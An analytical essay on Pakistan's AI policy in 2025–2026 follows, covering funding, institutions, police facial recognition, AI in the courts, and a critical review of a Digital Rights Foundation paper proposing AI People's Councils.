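The government made its biggest promise since the policy at the February summit, where the prime minister committed it to investing $1 billion in AI by 2030. Khan complained that officials had given no details. Press Information Department's *Indus AI Summit 2026 Concludes in Islamabad with Landmark Policy Frameworks* (2026) mentions computing infrastructure and research as purposes of the investment but does not break down the sum. It also announces 1,000 doctoral scholarships and training for a million people outside the IT profession, whereas the million trainees in the 2025 action plan were to be IT graduates.

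A budget followed in June. The government planned to spend 283 billion rupees (about $1 billion at 280 rupees to the dollar) between 2026 and 2031, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan plans Rs283b AI ecosystem programme* (2026). It proposed only 185 million rupees for the first year, less than a tenth of one per cent of the total. Nearly all of the money therefore depends on future budgets, though large programmes often start slowly. In July the government also launched a three-year plan to improve AI infrastructure across the public sector, according to Bilal's *Govt to Upgrade AI Infrastructure Across Public Sector in 3-Year Plan* (2026).

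The institutions have been slower still. In September, IANS's *Pakistan lacks resources, mechanisms to achieve its ambitious AI plans* (2026) cited a European Times report that the government had not yet set up the AI Council, more than a year after the cabinet's approval. IANS is an Indian news agency and not neutral on Pakistan, so the claim needs independent confirmation. But Sheikh, writing in a Pakistani newspaper that month, also described the machinery for enforcing the government's commitments as "still being assembled".

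On 27 October a minister told the Senate that the government was implementing a national AI ecosystem. Yet he described the 283-billion-rupee programme as one of its "most significant upcoming interventions", according to Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026). The report has no figures for people trained or projects funded, although many of the policy's targets were due by the end of the year.

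Pakistan has moved faster on AI governance abroad than at home. The deputy prime minister told the same session that the country had joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-led, Shanghai-based body with about fifty members. In November, The Express Tribune's *'AI must not deepen inequality'* (2026) reported that the IT minister had cited the $1 billion commitment while countries of the Global South remained outside AI governance. Khan has long complained of that exclusion too, but membership in the organization would not give Pakistanis the enforceable rights at home that she asks for.

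## The 2025 policy paper on emerging technologies

Khan set out these demands in most detail in her EU-funded paper for DRF, *Emerging Technologies in Pakistan: Towards a People-Centred Policy Framework* (December 2025). She mainly examines how new technology, above all AI, affects free expression, but she also covers policing, the courts and the people who label data for AI companies.

### The focus groups and the survey

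DRF held 11 focus groups between May and August 2025 with 79 people, 43 of them journalists and 36 students. The first four met in person in Peshawar and Islamabad in early May. DRF then moved the other seven online because of insecurity and restrictions on air travel. Sixty participants also filled in a voluntary survey. DRF interviewed four experts to check the findings.

Khan chose this design partly because of feminist standpoint theory, which holds that the people most affected by something understand parts of it that outsiders miss. Participants also wrote postcards from the future. One participant in Peshawar imagined a future with space travel and teleporting in which they still could not afford a holiday. Khan suggests that the state and companies could use similar exercises when they consult the public.

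The survey asked what worried people about emerging technology, and respondents could choose several answers:

| Concern | Respondents (of 60) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 39 | 65% |
| Disinformation or misinformation | 38 | 63% |
| AI-enabled censorship | 30 | 50% |
| Job losses | 25 | 42% |
| Algorithmic bias or discrimination | 24 | 40% |
| Silencing of dissenting voices | 22 | 37% |
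| State or corporate surveillance | 16 | 27% |

Yet 51 of the 60 (85 per cent) agreed that AI is a great tool for journalists, and only one disagreed. Forty-three (72 per cent) expected AI to have both good and bad effects on media and free expression, while 15 expected a positive effect and two a negative one. These answers are compatible because a tool can be useful and still carry risks. A student from Balochistan, for example, used AI to transcribe audio but did not know where the voice data went.

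The percentages describe these 60 people, not Pakistani journalists or students in general. Respondents had agreed to join a discussion run by a digital rights group and then chosen to answer its questions, and journalists probably worry about censorship more than most people do. Of the 79 participants, 19 came from Balochistan, the least populous province, and ten from Punjab, the most populous. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 or 13 percentage points, and the two most common concerns differ by only one respondent. The focus groups are more useful, because participants can raise problems that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire.

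The paper's gender table also contains a mistake. It lists 26 women and 38 men, a total of 64, while the regional table lists 31 women and 48 men, the correct total of 79. The difference matches the five women and ten men from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, so the gender table probably omits that province. The mistake does not affect the survey results. Neither table has a category for transgender participants, although Khan's recommendations cover them.

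Digital Rights Foundation was less careful in its publicity. Its press release, *New Report Reveals AI Threatens Privacy, Press Freedom in Pakistan* (2026), says half the participants worry about AI-enabled "monitoring", but the survey option was censorship, and only 27 per cent chose surveillance. The release also states that 84 per cent of Pakistani newsrooms use AI, a figure from another organisation's study of 39 outlets. The News' *Pakistan's AI policy lacks enforceable safeguards to protect rights* (2026) repeated both claims.

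### What participants described

Several journalists had found AI useful. A woman in Balochistan ran a one-person news channel with AI voice-overs and video editing because she could not afford to pay anyone a fair wage. A man in Sindh used it to improve his English before he sent work to his editor. Others thought newsrooms had begun to expect quick results and to value investigative reporting less. In Gilgit-Baltistan, one journalist found AI a poor research tool because the data on local issues was "simply not there". Another participant said that limited and slow internet made journalists there less likely to use tools such as ChatGPT.

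The most serious allegation came from a journalist in Peshawar, who said that people were using AI-generated videos in the conflict between Shias and Sunnis in Kurram, which has killed hundreds. Khan does not identify a video or trace its effects. The claim is plausible, but the press release overstates it as an established example of AI worsening the violence. Another journalist described the reverse problem, in which people dismiss genuine material as AI-generated.

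Participants also described deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings. A student from Swat said people had made them of women who were not even online. In Gilgit-Baltistan, the police arrested someone for making a fake image of a female politician, but many people who saw it never learned it was fake. A woman in the same discussion said the police were reluctant to act on such cases "unless the person is important".

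Police in Punjab registered three cases in February 2025 over alleged deepfakes of the province's chief minister, Maryam Nawaz, according to *Pakistan* (2026), a survey of AI in criminal justice from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The cases fit Khan's complaint. Because they all concern one powerful politician, they do not show how the police treat other women, but DRF's helpline had been receiving similar complaints about police indifference for years.

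### Facial recognition and predictive policing

In October 2025, police in Karachi reported their first arrest using facial recognition. The city's southern zone had 42 facial recognition cameras, and that month the chief minister of Sindh approved more than 4,700 further surveillance cameras. Islamabad planned another 3,200, of which 700 would be "AI-enabled". Officials call these networks Safe City projects. Khan objects that the authorities have published no risk assessment for any of them and have not explained what safeguards the networks have, if any.

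Police in Punjab also use Face Trace, which compares a person's face with government records. The Oxford survey lists about 16 million records from driving licences, 1.8 million from a criminal database, 1.3 million from police service centres and 300,000 from prisons. More than four-fifths of the records come from driving licences, so the police can search the faces of millions of people not suspected of a crime.

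Lahore's police have adopted software that predicts where crime will happen. It combines three years of police complaint reports with camera feeds, and officers use the results to plan patrols. The Oxford survey found limited evidence of tools that assess individuals, which would be more intrusive. But predicting places can still be unfair. If the police recorded more crime in a poor district because they patrolled it more, the software's predictions may lead them to keep patrolling it more.

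Khan says little about the possible benefits. Police in Islamabad credit their SkyEye system with about 2,700 arrests since 2023 and with dispatching officers almost 45 per cent faster. These figures do not show how many of those arrested were guilty, or how many the police would have caught anyway. Still, a case for suspending such systems should account for what the public would lose.

Her warning about protest has stronger support than the example she cites from Hong Kong. In *Creeping Digital Authoritarianism and (In)Security in Pakistan* (2026), Zoha Waseem, a criminologist at the University of Warwick, describes how Pakistani police used Safe City cameras to identify people after the May 2023 protests by opponents of the military's role in removing the prime minister, Imran Khan. According to the police, most of the people arrested afterwards had been identified this way. Waseem's interviewees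 said that the military had direct access to the footage.

Some of those protests were violent, and police in any country would use footage to find people who had set fires. The danger is that the same cameras record everyone who marched peacefully. Waseem believes the arrests have since deterred large demonstrations, though she accepts the technology's effect on ordinary people is hard to measure.

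### AI in the courts

The Supreme Court made its main statement on AI in a case between two brothers over a property in Lahore district, which one had rented to the other for 35,000 rupees a month. They had been in litigation since 2018, according to *Ishfaq Ahmed v. Mushtaq Ahmed*, a note on the case by Jamali (2025), a civil judge in Sindh. Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah decided for the landlord in 2025, then discussed the seven-year delay and how AI might reduce such delays. Pakistani courts had about 2.2 million pending cases in 2024.

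Shah thought AI could help judges with legal research, drafting and case management but must never replace them, because judging requires compassion and moral judgment. He warned about invented citations and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Dawn reported that he also asked the judiciary's policymaking committee to prepare guidelines. His remarks on AI were not needed to settle the rent dispute, so they are mainly advice to other judges.

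Khan shares Shah's concerns and adds others about inequality. Software trained on old judgments could repeat the courts' gender and class biases, and poor litigants might lack the money to challenge its errors. She notes that the EU's AI Act classes tools that help judges research and apply the law as high-risk but exempts purely administrative ones. The high-risk uses therefore include legal research, which Shah encouraged.

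The committee issued its guidelines in April 2026, according to Dawn's *NJPMC issues guidelines for AI use in judicial institutions* (2026). Under the *National Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Institutions of Pakistan*, judges who use AI must record their independent reasoning. Users must also be able to identify which parts of a document AI generated and explain how they verified them.

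These rules address some of Khan's concerns, but they give litigants no procedure for challenging AI-generated material and do not require an impact assessment. The committee also prefers local systems trained on Pakistani legal data, to avoid bias. Local data should reduce mistakes about Pakistani law, but if Khan is right about the old judgments, it could preserve the courts' prejudices.

There is now some evidence that AI can reduce court delays. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, a chatbot built for Pakistani courts, with training on how to use it. The second received the chatbot with general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. The Oxford survey reports that, at the median district's level of exposure, the chatbot with specific training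 led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, a rise of 6.3 per cent. This benefits people who wait years for a ruling, but the number of resolved cases does not measure whether the rulings were fair.

### The five principles

Khan groups her recommendations under solidarity, slowness, participation, intersectionality and human rights. By solidarity she means coalitions and collective action. Her main proposal under this heading is to create AI People's Councils at the federal and provincial levels, with binding powers to review high-risk uses of AI. They would supplement the AI Council planned in the national policy and take some control of the agenda from ministries and companies.

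For Khan, slowness means a moratorium on dangerous uses of technology, namely real-time facial recognition, predictive policing, mass surveillance and content filtering, until robust safeguards protect people's rights and judges oversee these systems. The police already use several of these systems and would have to switch them off. Khan does not say who would decide that the safeguards were good enough to switch them on again.

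She also wants compulsory human rights impact assessments, similar to the algorithmic ones she suggested in her UNDP essay. Independent assessors would conduct them and publish all their findings. Before police in Lahore used software to direct patrols, for example, an assessor could have checked whether the complaint records were skewed against poor districts. But Khan asks for an assessment of "all AI deployment in governance", which could include a program that transcribes meeting minutes. An exemption for minor administrative tasks, like the one she quotes from European law, would exclude such programs.

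On participation, she asks for journalists, women's groups and marginalised communities to have a role at every stage of policymaking, including seats on governing bodies. Elsewhere in the paper, she says that officials who consult civil society should explain why they accepted some recommendations and rejected others. In 2022, she had wanted foreign technology companies to do the same.

Intersectionality is the idea that disadvantages such as gender, class and ethnicity combine, so a technology can harm some people much more than others. Khan mainly recommends adding protections against AI-driven harassment to the existing legal framework, including PECA, through rules or police protocols. She also criticises the national policy for ignoring the workers who build AI, and wants labour law to cover everyone who works on it, including subcontractors. Children in Pakistan have reportedly been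 labelling training data.

Her human rights recommendations begin with removing every PECA provision that criminalises legitimate speech. She also wants a data protection law, reasoned notices whenever an authority uses an automated system to block or remove content, and judicial oversight of all such removals. These changes could help users greatly. Amnesty found that the telecommunication regulator rarely notified people before it blocked content, according to Dawn's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* (2025). The regulator had blocked more than 1.4 million web addresses since 2016. Courts could not review that many decisions in advance, so a right of appeal would be more realistic.

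### Regulation and the fear of censorship

Many participants were wary of an AI law. A man in Peshawar thought it would be premature. A student from Gilgit-Baltistan said regulation was ideally the state's responsibility, but that people in power misused laws to control narratives. Those wary of a law preferred codes of conduct, ethical guidelines and public education. Some distrusted Pakistani-made AI for the same reason, and a student in Islamabad predicted it would "say what our government wants it to say".

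Khan understands this fear but argues that without enforceable rules, companies and officials can ignore their commitments. She believes regulation can be separated from control and censorship if it is built around human rights. She says little in that passage about how to do this, but her recommendations make the argument more convincing because most of them would restrict the police, regulators and companies. Neither a duty to publish impact assessments nor the 2023 data protection bill's right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing would give anyone a new power to arrest journalists.

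Deepfakes and disinformation are harder to address, because a law against them has to define what people may not publish. Khan mostly recommends fairly safe measures: education, fact-checking and better police procedures. But she also quotes DRF's complaint that a 2024 AI bill did not address the risks of synthetic content, so she seems to want some legislation. Parliament's most recent attempt to punish false information was the 2025 amendment to PECA, and the authorities soon used it against journalists.

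Khan recommends both repealing PECA's speech offences and regulating AI, but does not say which should come first. The order matters because the participants would have good reason to fear a broad AI law passed while those offences remained. Parliament could regulate AI with much less risk if it repealed them first.

### The AI People's Councils

Khan takes the idea of People's Councils from *Resisting AI* (2022), a book by Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in creative and social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London. In an interview with Computer Weekly, McQuillan argued that governments and companies were deciding, with little input from ordinary people, how AI would affect people's lives. Goldsmiths' page on the book describes his alternative as a "bottom up politics of people's councils". Khan notes that McQuillan calls the councils "self-constituting", which suggests that people would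 set them up on their own authority.

A council with binding powers, however, needs a law, and someone would have to decide who sits on it, who pays for it and what happens when a ministry ignores its ruling. If the government made those decisions, it could fill the council with allies, and its plan to put the IT minister in charge of the AI Council adds to that concern. A council that people formed themselves would be more independent, but it could not stop the police from buying cameras.

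One possible compromise between independence and legal force would be to treat People's Councils like trade unions. Workers form unions themselves, and the law gives recognised unions certain rights against employers. Parliament could similarly recognise councils that met basic conditions, such as open membership and published accounts, and give them the right to review AI systems. The state could still abuse its power to recognise councils, but it would have less control than if it appointed their members. Khan does not suggest this or any other compromise.

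She also seems to assume that the councils would protect the people most at risk, but the groups already best organised could dominate the councils. In 2021 Khan herself found overwhelming resistance to feminism on Pakistani TikTok, and a council could vote for more surveillance of women in the name of safety. A rule reserving seats for women and minorities would help, but someone would have to write it.

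In *Resisting AI*, a review of McQuillan's book, Stürmer and Carrigan (2023) thought the book raised important concerns but lacked the detailed technical analysis to support its claims about AI's social effects. The case for councils is mainly political and does not depend on that analysis. But a council reviewing facial recognition would need members or advisers who could judge whether the technology's error rates were acceptable.

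### Reception

DRF launched the paper in Islamabad on 14 January 2026 at a meeting of more than 40 people, which Digital Rights Foundation's newsletter *January 2026* (2026) describes as a closed-door roundtable. Participants included officials from the information and human rights ministries, the telecommunication regulator and the national cybercrime agency. DRF's list does not mention the IT ministry, which wrote the AI policy and would have to carry out many of the recommendations.

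Digital Rights Foundation reported a "clear consensus" at the meeting but quoted no Pakistani official. It listed priorities including impact assessments, a data protection law and "participatory AI oversight bodies". The list omits the proposals that would restrict the state most: the moratorium, the repeal of PECA's speech offences and binding powers for the councils. The cybercrime agency had brought the case against Imaan Mazari-Hazir and Hadi Ali Chattha, so its attendance is weak evidence that it agreed with Khan.

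Most of the published praise came from Jeroen Willems of the EU delegation, who said the research grounded policy discussions in "local realities and lived experiences". The EU had paid for the paper, so he was not impartial. In The Friday Times, Fouzia Yazdani highlighted the paper's description of AI as a "registry of power", a phrase Khan quoted from the scholar Kate Crawford. Waseem's essay three months later supports the paper's concerns about police cameras but does not cite it.

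As of July 2026, according to the Oxford survey, Pakistan still had no law specifically on AI, and the data protection bill remained unenacted.
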